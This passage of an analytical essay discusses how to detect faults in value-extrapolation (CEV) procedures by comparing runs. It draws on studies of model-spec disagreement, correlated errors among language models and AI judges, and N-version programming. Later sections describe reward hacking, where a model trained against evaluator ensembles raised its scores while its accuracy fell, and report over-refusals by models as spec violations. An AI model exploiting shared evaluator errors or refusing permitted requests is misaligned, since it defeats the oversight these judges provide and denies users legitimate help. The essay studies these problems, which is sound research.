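Suppose the policy is to let adults erase their own painful memories. A team wants to know how many people would support it after extrapolation, and varies three parameters with two settings each. At short distance, people learn the relevant facts and think about them for a month. At long distance, they also grow up together for another fifty years. The arguments about relief from suffering come either before or after the arguments about knowing one's own past. The population is either everyone alive or adults only. This gives eight runs, with invented results:

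| Order of argument | Population | Support at short distance | Support at long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief first | Everyone | 80% | 30% |
| Relief first | Adults only | 78% | 28% |
| Relief last | Everyone | 82% | 32% |
| Relief last | Adults only | 80% | 30% |

To find the cause of the disagreement, the team averages the four runs at each setting. Support averages 80% at short distance and 30% at long distance, a difference of 50 points. Order and population each make a difference of 2 points. Support averages 54% with relief first and 56% with relief last, and 56% for everyone and 54% for adults only. The distance comparison is fair because the short-distance and long-distance runs contain the same four combinations of order and population.

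Averages can mislead when two parameters act together. If support were 30% in the long-distance runs with relief first and 80% in all the others, distance and order would each show an average effect of 25 points, although neither would have any effect alone. The team therefore has to look at the individual runs too. In the table, support drops by 50 points in every row, so distance has the same effect whatever the order and population.

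No single run would have revealed this, even with an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. Yudkowsky imagines an approximate extrapolation that assigns 99% probability to a perfect one showing between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something. All four short-distance results fall in that range. But the range covers only errors in approximating one definition of what people would want. A long-distance run could assign the same probability to a range of 28% to 32%, and both ranges could be correct for their own definitions.

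The team should also repeat some runs with identical settings, because a difference of 2 points means little if identical runs differ by 3. Testing every combination of ten parameters with two settings each would take 1,024 runs, so a team would probably have to choose a subset.

### What the disagreement could mean

The drop in support might come from a faulty procedure. Modelling fifty years of growth takes many steps, and small mistakes can add up. An error that lowered support by one point a year would be too small to notice after a month but would produce the whole drop after fifty years.

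Another possible explanation is that people's values leave the question open. Someone may care about relief from suffering and about knowing her own past without having settled which matters more. Some ways of growing up would lead her to favour erasing memories, and others would lead her to oppose it. None of the runs would then misrepresent her values, because she has no settled view on the question. This explanation would fit better if the order of the arguments had caused the large difference in support. Support dropped equally with both orders, so something about the longer extrapolation seems to push people in one direction.

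Both results may also be accurate if the runs extrapolated people's views to different distances. People might support a policy after a month's thought and reject it after fifty years of growing up. Someone then has to decide which opinion should govern their lives now, and that may be a question of values, which more computing power would not settle.

Running the procedure at intermediate distances can help to separate these explanations. If support falls suddenly between year 19 and year 20, the team can check what happened in the model then. The modelled people may have met a new argument, which actual people could read and judge, or the software may have lost some of its data. A steady decline is harder to interpret, because either gradual growth or accumulating error could cause it. In that case, the team might follow real people for five years and see whether their opinions change as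 the model predicted.

Finding where the runs diverge may still not show which step was a mistake. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a series of versions of Armstrong, each more altruistic than the last, whose concern spreads until it reaches things like rocks. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagines showing the series to a young AI as an example of how CEV should not work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and to state a general rule against it. Readers disagreed about which step that was. One blamed the first, because "more altruism" is too vague an instruction to preserve anyone's values, while another blamed the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them.

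A disagreement between runs is more alarming when the parameter that differs between them shouldn't affect the result. What people really want shouldn't depend on which random numbers a simulation used, so a 50-point difference from that source would be strong evidence of a fault. Extrapolation distance should affect the result, because there would be no reason to model fifty years of growth if it never changed anyone's mind.

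The case is less clear when runs differ in the order of arguments. Another reader of Armstrong's post suspected that a hundred heartwarming stories could change what a person cares about. A designer might fairly reject an extrapolation that depends on when the person hears the stories. But people's values form through a sequence of experiences, and an average over many sequences may not describe any real person.

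Extrapolating over long distances may also cause trouble for even a sound procedure. According to *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, an online discussion, a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat other people in much the same way from day to day, yet would design very different universes if they had complete power. Extrapolating them towards the people they wish they were would draw on those ideals, so agreement becomes harder the further the procedure goes. One reply was that the procedure should model people in concrete situations, where ideology matters less. Another was that people who disagreed would learn to compromise.

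This tension can explain a fall in support towards an even split, but it explains the table less well. At 30% support, 70% are opposed, so people agree with one another nearly as much as before, but on the opposite answer.

### Whether any run is the right one

Carlsmith doubts that there is a correct setting to find. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons the present Joe cannot understand. The present Joe would prefer happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have lost touch with everything Joe cares about. No one can check whether Joe's values changed by comparing them with a record in his brain, because human values are a tangle of feelings, habits and beliefs, and the idealization is supposed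 to determine what they amount to.

Extrapolation runs can disagree even without involving superhuman minds. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. Extrapolating an altruist's values would produce an egoist if the run included the novel and an altruist if it did not. The altruist would regard the novel as brainwashing, while the egoist would think it had enlightened him.

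Carlsmith considers three ways a designer could choose between such procedures. The first is to give everyone full information, but no fact settles how much weight a general principle should have against a strong intuition. The second is to use each person's present views about how to reflect, but those views may conflict or be mistaken. The third is to ask which procedure the idealized person would choose, but this is circular and rules out very little, since even brainwashing can produce a person who approves of having been brainwashed.

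Carlsmith concedes that very different procedures might happen to lead to the same values. Even if they don't, the resulting values may overlap. He doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so they can still warn him against that. But where the selves disagree, he thinks that none has automatic authority over him and that he must choose which to listen to.

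If Carlsmith is right, runs can disagree even when none of them contains an error. Their disagreement could still reveal an error in the specification as a whole. A specification that treats one run's result as *the* thing people would want is wrong if several equally good runs would give different results.

### Acting only where the runs agree

When extrapolations diverge, Yudkowsky would limit what the AI does in response. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, CEV should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

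In the example, an AI following this rule would not impose a policy on erasing memories. Leaving options open is harder when there is a deadline. If a species will be extinct within a year unless the AI intervenes, waiting for the runs to agree has the same result as deciding not to intervene. Agreement would not make it safe to act either, since all the runs might share a mistake.

Yudkowsky would also let the procedure search for a coherent answer. It could first try extrapolating far enough for people's wishes to cohere, then try a different order of evaluation, and give up if neither worked. The order of evaluation is the order in which the procedure does its calculations, such as whether it first determines which of his desires Fred thinks should count. The search must be small, look only for coherence, accept an adequate answer rather than look for the best one, and not force agreement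 where there is none. A Last Judge must also check that the answer makes sense.

This search could hide a warning signal. If 80% support counts as coherent, the procedure will stop at short distance and never make the long-distance run that contradicts the short-distance result. Anyone testing the specification should therefore continue making runs after the procedure has found an answer, and record every run, including those the procedure discards.

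Some disagreement may be harmless. Yudkowsky expects that different starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and he would accept any of them that gave people a good place to live. To check whether a disagreement is harmless, the team can show the outcome chosen in one run to the people modelled in another. If both groups would be content with either outcome, the disagreement matters little. It matters much more if the people in the long-distance runs are horrified by the erasing of memories than if they mildly dislike it, and the 30% figure is compatible with either reaction.

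### Many starting points, few endpoints

Runs can also agree for the wrong reason. In the comments on his post, Armstrong suggested counting the attractors, the endpoints at which extrapolations settle. If many different starting values lead to only a few endpoints, he argued, the procedure determines the outcome more than people's values do. A reader replied that the extrapolations might instead converge because objective morality exists and people have discovered it.

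Armstrong imagined ten trillion moral starting points converging on a thousand endpoints. He thought that was too many endpoints for a single objective morality, and that the process would clearly be flawed. One reader suggested that morality might have several right answers. Another asked why this was a flaw at all, since optimization processes often have infinitely many starting points and only a few acceptable endpoints. A later reader guessed that Armstrong's real concern was having more than one endpoint.

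The objection to Armstrong seems right, but limited. Sorting a shuffled pack of cards turns an enormous number of starting orders into one final order, and nobody thinks that makes sorting flawed. But people can tell that sorting has worked because they know what a sorted pack looks like. Yudkowsky's potted plant also gives everyone the same answer if its leaves always wave westward, so counting endpoints cannot distinguish a good procedure from one that ignores people entirely.

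A better test is to keep the parameters fixed and change the people. The team could give the procedure data about imaginary people who don't care about knowing their own past. If long-distance support for erasing memories stays at 30%, the procedure is probably ignoring a value that should affect the result. If support rises to 90%, the procedure is at least responding to that value.

With Armstrong's numbers, an average of ten billion starting moralities would lead to each endpoint. That might be acceptable if those ten billion resembled one another in the ways people care about most. It would be a bad sign if nearly identical moralities led to very different endpoints, because a small error in the data could then lead to the wrong endpoint.

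### Finding faults by disagreement

Machine-learning researchers have long used disagreement to decide which cases to examine. In *query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, several models learn from the same labelled examples, and a person then labels a case on which the models disagree. Suppose a plant survives at 20°C and wilts at 40°C, and four models fit these facts by putting the limit at 24, 28, 32 and 36°C. All four predict that the plant will survive at 22°C, so testing that temperature would probably not help to choose between them. At 30°C, two predict survival and two predict wilting, so a test will show that two are wrong.

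Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, applied a related idea to the documents in which AI companies describe how their language models should behave. They began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and used language models to write requests that bring each pair into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Writing it as asked may be bad for the company. They also wrote versions in which the user already leans towards one of the two values, and ended with over 300,000 varied conflicts.

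Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value in a conflict, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then placed every model's answer on the scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' positions, calculated for both values, and the larger of the two results counts:

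disagreement = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2).

For example, if five models score 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 on one value and all score 3 on the other, the standard deviations are 2 and 0, so the disagreement score is 2. Zhang and colleagues treated a score of at least 1.5 as high. More than 220,000 conflicts produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it across most of the twelve models.

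The researchers then asked whether disagreement pointed to problems in a specification. They examined five OpenAI models because OpenAI had trained them all to follow the same published Model Spec. Three language models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with it, and an answer failed if the majority found it either non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 9.7% of high-disagreement cases, compared with 0.7% of low-disagreement cases.

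If the specification is clear, at least one of five very different answers should usually comply with it. When all five fail, its requirements may be incompatible. In some cases, one principle required the models to assume that users had good intentions, while others restricted dangerous information. Refusing a request that might be legitimate research broke the first principle, and fulfilling it broke the restrictions.

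In another comparison, with 1,000 conflicts in each sample, all five models failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen conflicts, 3.6% of those on which the twelve models disagreed, and 5.1% of those on which OpenAI's own models disagreed. Disagreement between models with the same specification may be a better guide to such failures than disagreement between different companies' models, which may differ on purpose. However, the gap between 3.6% and 5.1% could be due to chance.

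Looking for disagreement between models is a good way to search for faults. But in about 90% of high-disagreement cases, at least one model complied with the specification. Some of these cases revealed an omission in the specification rather than a contradiction. For example, when a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer means of protection. Both kinds of answer complied because the specification gave no guidance on which was better.

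The size of the effect depends heavily on the judges. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement cases in which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. The judges often differed about what the specification meant. For example, they disagreed about whether a homeschool science curriculum that leaves out evolution is factually inaccurate or merely incomplete.

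The method also misses faults on which the models agree. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. In the researchers' view, these refusals violated the specification's principles about presenting any point of view, but because the models agreed, the score did not flag them.

### How far the results carry over

The search method would transfer easily. A team could put thousands of difficult questions to all eight runs and rank the questions by how much the answers vary. The results on erasing memories have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so that policy would probably come near the top. The team could then find the parameter responsible, because it chose every difference between the runs. This is harder with language models. OpenAI's models, for example, differ in size, training data and much else.

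The figures of 9.7% and 0.7% do not apply to extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues could compare each answer with a written document, even though the judges disagreed about what the document meant. Extrapolation has no correct answers to check against, so nobody can count how often all eight runs "fail", and there may be nobody to supply the correct label that query by committee relies on.

The remedy differs too. A company that finds a case its specification does not cover can write a new rule, but if the designers of an extrapolation procedure settle a disputed case by writing in their preferred verdict, they replace what people would want with what they themselves want. The designers can correct a software error or wrong data, but they may have no authority to settle a disagreement that remains after those corrections.

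### Simulated reflection

Philosophers have compared runs of a much simpler procedure. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they fit. An imaginary person starts with some commitments, such as the view that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. The computer finds the theory that scores best with those commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. The score is

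*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness.

*Account* is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments, *systematicity* is how much the theory implies relative to the number of principles it uses, and *faithfulness* is how well the person has kept her original commitments. The three weights add up to 1, and a designer has to choose them, just as the designer of an extrapolation has to choose a distance.

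Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always stops, because no adjustment lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. Even a bad choice of weights therefore leads to a stable result. Likewise, the stability of an extrapolation doesn't show that its settings were right.

They also show that if several sets of weights produce the same best outcomes, every mixture of those weights does too, which could save a team many runs. For example, outcome P might score 0.9 for account, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.8 for faithfulness, while outcome Q scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6.

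| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

P wins with the first two sets of weights, so it must also win with the third, which is halfway between them, because the score is a weighted sum and the starting commitments stay the same. The fourth set lies outside that range and gives a different winner. The same inference does not work for extrapolation distance, which is not a weight in the sum. Extrapolations over one year and fifty years could agree while one over twenty years gave a different answer.

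Later simulations tested whether people with different starting views come to agree. Freivogel (2023) found that a formal model of reflective equilibrium increased agreement but did not lead everyone to one result, and concluded that the method supports several positions but not just any position. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found that every member of their simulated communities reached an equilibrium, but the communities rarely converged on a small number of them. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) reports a wider set of tests, covering four versions of the Beisbart model with many weights and starting points. The simulations concern small sets of sentences, not human minds, but a richer procedure has more parameters that could affect its results. A commenter in *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*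 suggests that even one person might have several equilibria, depending on the order in which she hears arguments, or might keep moving among them forever.

In these models, different results are common even when the software works exactly as intended, so disagreement alone is a poor warning sign. If 90% of faulty specifications and 80% of sound ones produce some disagreement, seeing it raises the chance of error only from 10% to about 11%. Disagreement caused by something that should not matter is far more informative. If changing the random numbers alters the verdict in 30% of faulty specifications and 2% of sound ones, seeing this raises the chance of error from 10% to 62.5%. These rates are invented too.

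### Changes whose effect is known in advance

A team can avoid some arguments about values by making a change whose effect it can predict. Suppose that erasing memories causes headaches, and that a new version of the technique is identical except that it does not cause them. Support for the technique should not fall. If it drops from 80% to 60%, something is wrong, whatever the right extrapolation distance is and whether or not people ought to erase their memories.

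Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this kind of test on language models. Earlier researchers had found that such models have coherent preferences and that larger models are more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues wrote weaker and stronger versions of statements from that work to make ladders of seven statements, ordered from least to most desirable. They checked the ladders and kept 100. They then asked models to choose between each statement on a ladder and each of 30 fixed statements from outside it, 20 times per pair.

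As the statements on a ladder improve, a model with coherent preferences should choose them over a given outside statement at least as often. On average, the models did so in only 59.5% of comparisons between a whole ladder and an outside statement, ranging from 10.1% for a base model with no further training to 80.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. The test is strict, since a single dip from 50% to 48% along the ladder counts as a failure, and the general trend was usually upward. When the models compared two statements from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they did not simply misunderstand the ladders. A model could prefer a better statement to a worse one and still choose the worse one more often against an outside alternative.

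Reasoning before answering raised the score of the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3% to 58.2% and also helped the two larger ones. However, it lowered the score of one version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Size did not explain the differences, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more coherent than the largest, with or without reasoning. Newer models have since replaced those in the study and may do better.

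None of these models was extrapolating human values. The results matter if an extrapolation procedure uses language models to predict what people would want, because an incoherent predictor could produce disagreement that has nothing to do with the people. A team could check for this by putting ladders of policies through every run. If support rises and falls erratically along the ladders, the team should repair the predictor before drawing any conclusion from the 50-point drop.

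The models with reasoning turned on were least coherent about personal freedom, at 39%, and religion, at 43%, compared with 89% for questions about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training data, since people disagree deeply about freedom and religion. If so, incoherent answers could accurately describe people as they are, but they would still be a fault in an extrapolation, which is supposed to describe people who have had time to notice which options they prefer and choose accordingly.

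## Errors that all the runs share

Erratic prediction errors make the runs differ, but a team that investigates only disagreements will miss an error that every run shares. For example, the model of human psychology used in all eight runs might underestimate how much people come to value knowing their own past. Every run would then overstate support for erasing memories, whatever the distance, the order of the arguments or the population. Zhang and colleagues' search missed a shared error in the same way when all the OpenAI models refused to write the vaccine essay.

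### What comparing runs can measure

The error of run *i* has two parts:

error<sub>i</sub> = *s* + *d*<sub>i</sub>.

Here *s* is the shared error, which is the same in every run, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the individual error, which averages zero and varies independently from run to run. If two runs estimate the same quantity, the difference between their results is

(*s* + *d*<sub>1</sub>) − (*s* + *d*<sub>2</sub>) = *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>,

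so the shared error cancels. It also has no effect on the standard deviation, because adding the same number to every result leaves them equally far apart. Comparing runs can therefore tell a team how large the individual errors are, but the comparison would look the same whether *s* was 0 or 30.

Averaging doesn't help either. If individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, averaging *N* runs shrinks them to about σ/√*N* and leaves *s* as it was:

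typical error of the average = √(*s*² + σ²/*N*).

Suppose a flawless extrapolation would find 77% support for a policy, but an error shared by all the runs adds 3 percentage points, and each run's individual error is typically 1 point. A team that makes 25 runs will get an average of about 80%. From the spread of the results, it will calculate a typical error of 1/√25 = 0.2 points for that average and report a range of roughly 79.6% to 80.4%. The actual typical error is √(9 + 0.04), or about 3.01 points. It would have been 3.16 points with a single run, so the other 24 runs reduced it by only 5%. With 2,500 runs, the calculated error would fall to 0.02 points, but the actual error would still be about 3 points.

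These proportions are realistic for some language models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each error as above, with *s* as a model's average error on a given question. In a typical model, *s* accounted for about 91% of the variance in errors, compared with 9/(9 + 1) = 90% in the example. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

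Statisticians measure this loss with an effective number of independent answers, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between errors. At ρ = 0.9, 25 runs are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. In the study, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models see one another's answers and revise their own. Three rounds of this reduced the spread of answers within teams by 93% but barely changed the shared error. Although the models were small, the result is a reason for caution about CEV, which models people "growing up farther together". The modelled people may agree because they have influenced one another, without getting closer to the right answer.

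### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs by having several people write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, both will fail on one in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the independence assumption with 27 programs written by students, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and a program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly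 tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so using two didn't help. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its results. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that these mistakes arose because some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone, and they did not blame the specification. The students'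 answers to a questionnaire about which parts gave them trouble were surprisingly similar.

Some advocates of the voting method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. Forty years after the experiment, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with AI agents in place of students. The agents, which used models from several companies, wrote 48 working programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them when they are nearly in a line. This mistake appeared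 in programs in all three languages.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible trios, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, the worst of which failed on 10,469 inputs. But almost a third of the trios still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs and at most 419. As the formula predicts, voting removed most of the individual failures but left a set of shared ones.

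All of this required a reference program. Without one, a team that saw three programs agree could not have known that all three were wrong. Engineers also cannot always determine by experiment whether programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

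### Language models make the same mistakes

An extrapolation procedure would probably use AI models to predict what people would want, so it matters whether different companies' models err independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions with more options, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

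Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. However, comparing models will not reveal an error that they all make.

Measuring similarity between accurate models is tricky, because they agree often simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score that, in its simplest form, is

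similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For these two models on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or about 0.813. If they agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means they are no more alike than independent models and 1 means they are identical. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models and found that similarity between different developers' models rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and they could not establish its cause.

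More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers to a question was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A procedure built on better models may therefore produce runs that agree more, partly because they are right more often and partly because they share the errors that remain.

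Shared mistakes can even make a majority less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so sometimes only a minority gave the right answer. A team comparing extrapolation runs should therefore find out why a lone run differs from the rest before discarding it.

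### Questions the data cannot settle

Runs can also agree on a wrong answer when each of them fits the available evidence perfectly. Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, study this in materials science. Suppose researchers have measured materials containing element A and materials containing element B, but none containing both. One theory predicts some property of a material by a formula *g*(*x*), and another predicts it by

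*g*(*x*) + λ*x*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>B</sub>,

where *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> are the amounts of the two elements. In every measured sample one of these amounts is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the data fit equally well whatever λ is. Models that all leave out the term will agree about materials containing both elements, and they may all be badly wrong. Sevi and Laulainen prove that agreement between models does not certify that the data settle the question. More measurements of the same kind cannot help, but measuring samples that contain both elements can.

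In real data on catalysts, disagreement between models gave no useful indication of which pairs of elements would be hardest to predict (a rank correlation of −0.03). Measuring just 20 materials containing both elements of a pair gave a much better indication, with correlations up to 0.54.

Extrapolation depends heavily on combinations that nobody has observed. Suppose 80% of people support erasing memories at first. Support is 75% among those who study the facts in detail and 70% among those who think about it for ten years, but nobody has done both. If the two effects add up, support among people who did both would be 65%. If detailed knowledge combined with long reflection changes minds in a way that neither does alone, it might be 35%. Both figures are consistent with everything observed so far, and if all eight runs add the effects, they will all produce 65%.

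In this case, the team could ask people to do both and wait ten years, but it could not run that test on a person with complete information and two centuries of further growth. It can only test smaller combinations and hope that the pattern continues.

### What extrapolation runs have in common

The eight runs on erasing memories differed in three parameters and shared everything else. They started from the same facts about actual people, so if the AI had wrongly recorded what Fred wanted, all eight would have extrapolated the wrong wish. They also used the same model of how people change. Yudkowsky worried that avoiding conscious simulations might introduce a systematic bias, and every run would have that bias.

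All eight runs also used the same definition of "better informed". If the designers counted statistics about traumatic memories as information but not the experience of living with such memories, every modelled person would lack the same knowledge, and changing the order of the arguments would not supply it.

Training data are another likely source of shared errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures may explain this. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will miss by the same amount whatever happens. Spiro also found that the models were biased on much the same subjects as human forecasters had been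 before ChatGPT, although this comparison covered only five subjects. If models pick up human biases from human writing, an extrapolation based on those models may preserve errors it was supposed to correct.

A shared error does more damage when an AI searches for options that score well. Researchers saw this with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* proposed training several reward models and using the lowest of their scores, which works as long as at least one of them does not overrate the answer. Later that year, *Helping or Herding?* reported that these ensembles reduced the problem without eliminating it, because all the reward models made some of the same errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators at once kept earning higher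 scores while its accuracy at school mathematics fell. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) has since addressed the narrower question of which part of the evaluators' error survives averaging and how far a limited search can exploit it.

Acting only where all the runs agree is similar to judging each policy by its lowest score from any run. If each of eight runs independently approved 10% of harmful policies by mistake, only one harmful policy in a hundred million would pass all eight. But if a shared error made all eight approve the same 1% of harmful policies, an AI that considered 10,000 harmful policies would find about 100 that every run approved.

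### Making the runs more independent

Knight and Leveson doubted that separate teams would produce enough diversity by chance. They pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways duplicate parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. Superficial changes may achieve little, as Ron and colleagues found when they varied the programming language, the tool and the AI model. In *Helping or Herding?*, ensembles worked better when their members had gone through the long initial stage of training separately than when only the final stage differed, which suggests that early differences matter more than later ones.

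A more diverse panel of judges can also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But the three most accurate judges reached 93.3% by themselves. A weak judge with unusual errors may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding them.

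The earliest choices in extrapolation are the theory of idealization, the people who apply it and the evidence they use. One team could ask what people would desire with full information, another could bring people's principles and judgments into reflective equilibrium, and a third could rely on assemblies of actual people who study a question for several months. Each team would write its own definition of "better informed", gather its own data and build its own predictor. The teams should record their verdicts before they see one another's, because discussion can produce agreement without reducing error. A judge built by the same procedure as the runs would help little in detecting the errors they share.

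Even these teams would share the assumptions of their time. Three teams in 1800, with three different theories, might all have concluded that people would never accept interracial marriage. A team that included people harmed by the prevailing view would have had a better chance of dissenting.

Runs based on different theories will also disagree more often when nothing has gone wrong. If Carlsmith is right that several idealizations can be equally defensible, three teams that made no mistakes could reach three different verdicts. Using different theories therefore misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Nearly identical runs are still useful for finding software faults.

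### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between different models can be a strong sign that an answer is right. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve problems separately, then used their most common answer to choose among twelve solutions written by one of them. On 30 problems from a mathematics contest, this method picked a correct solution 57% of the time, succeeding whenever the twelve included a correct solution. Taking the majority answer among the twelve succeeded only 37% of the time, because one model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

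The panel never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to the contest problems. It did so on 3% of graduate-level science questions and on 14% of questions in a broad multiple-choice test. Liu explains the difference by three properties: how accurate the models are, how strongly their errors correlate, and how often wrong models choose the *same* wrong answer. In Liu's model, the chance that all *M* members agree on a wrong answer is

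*q*<sup>M</sup> × (chance that all *M* are wrong),

where *q* is the probability that a wrong member gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so *q* is 1.

Suppose four runs are each right 70% of the time. Liu's model then gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | *q* | All four right | All four give the same wrong answer | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
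|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24% | 0.8% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 12% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | 98% |

When the runs' errors are correlated and the question is yes-or-no, four agreeing runs are only a little more trustworthy than one. When wrong answers can vary, agreement is strong evidence even at the same correlation. "Should adults be free to erase painful memories?" is therefore a poor question for comparing runs. It would be better to ask each run which memories people would want to erase, with what safeguards, and for what reasons, because mistaken runs then have many ways to differ. This works less well for runs built on the same model of a person, which may produce the same wrong details and so have a *q* close to 1.

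Liu could measure accuracy, correlation and *q* because the problems had known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. A team working on extrapolation could have each procedure predict how people's opinions will change during a year-long course, and count how often the procedures get the same predictions wrong. This would test only how well the procedures predict, as would checking forecasts of regret against a survey, because a procedure can predict perfectly what people will think after the course even if the course teaches them the wrong things.

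## Outcomes that contradict confident moral judgments

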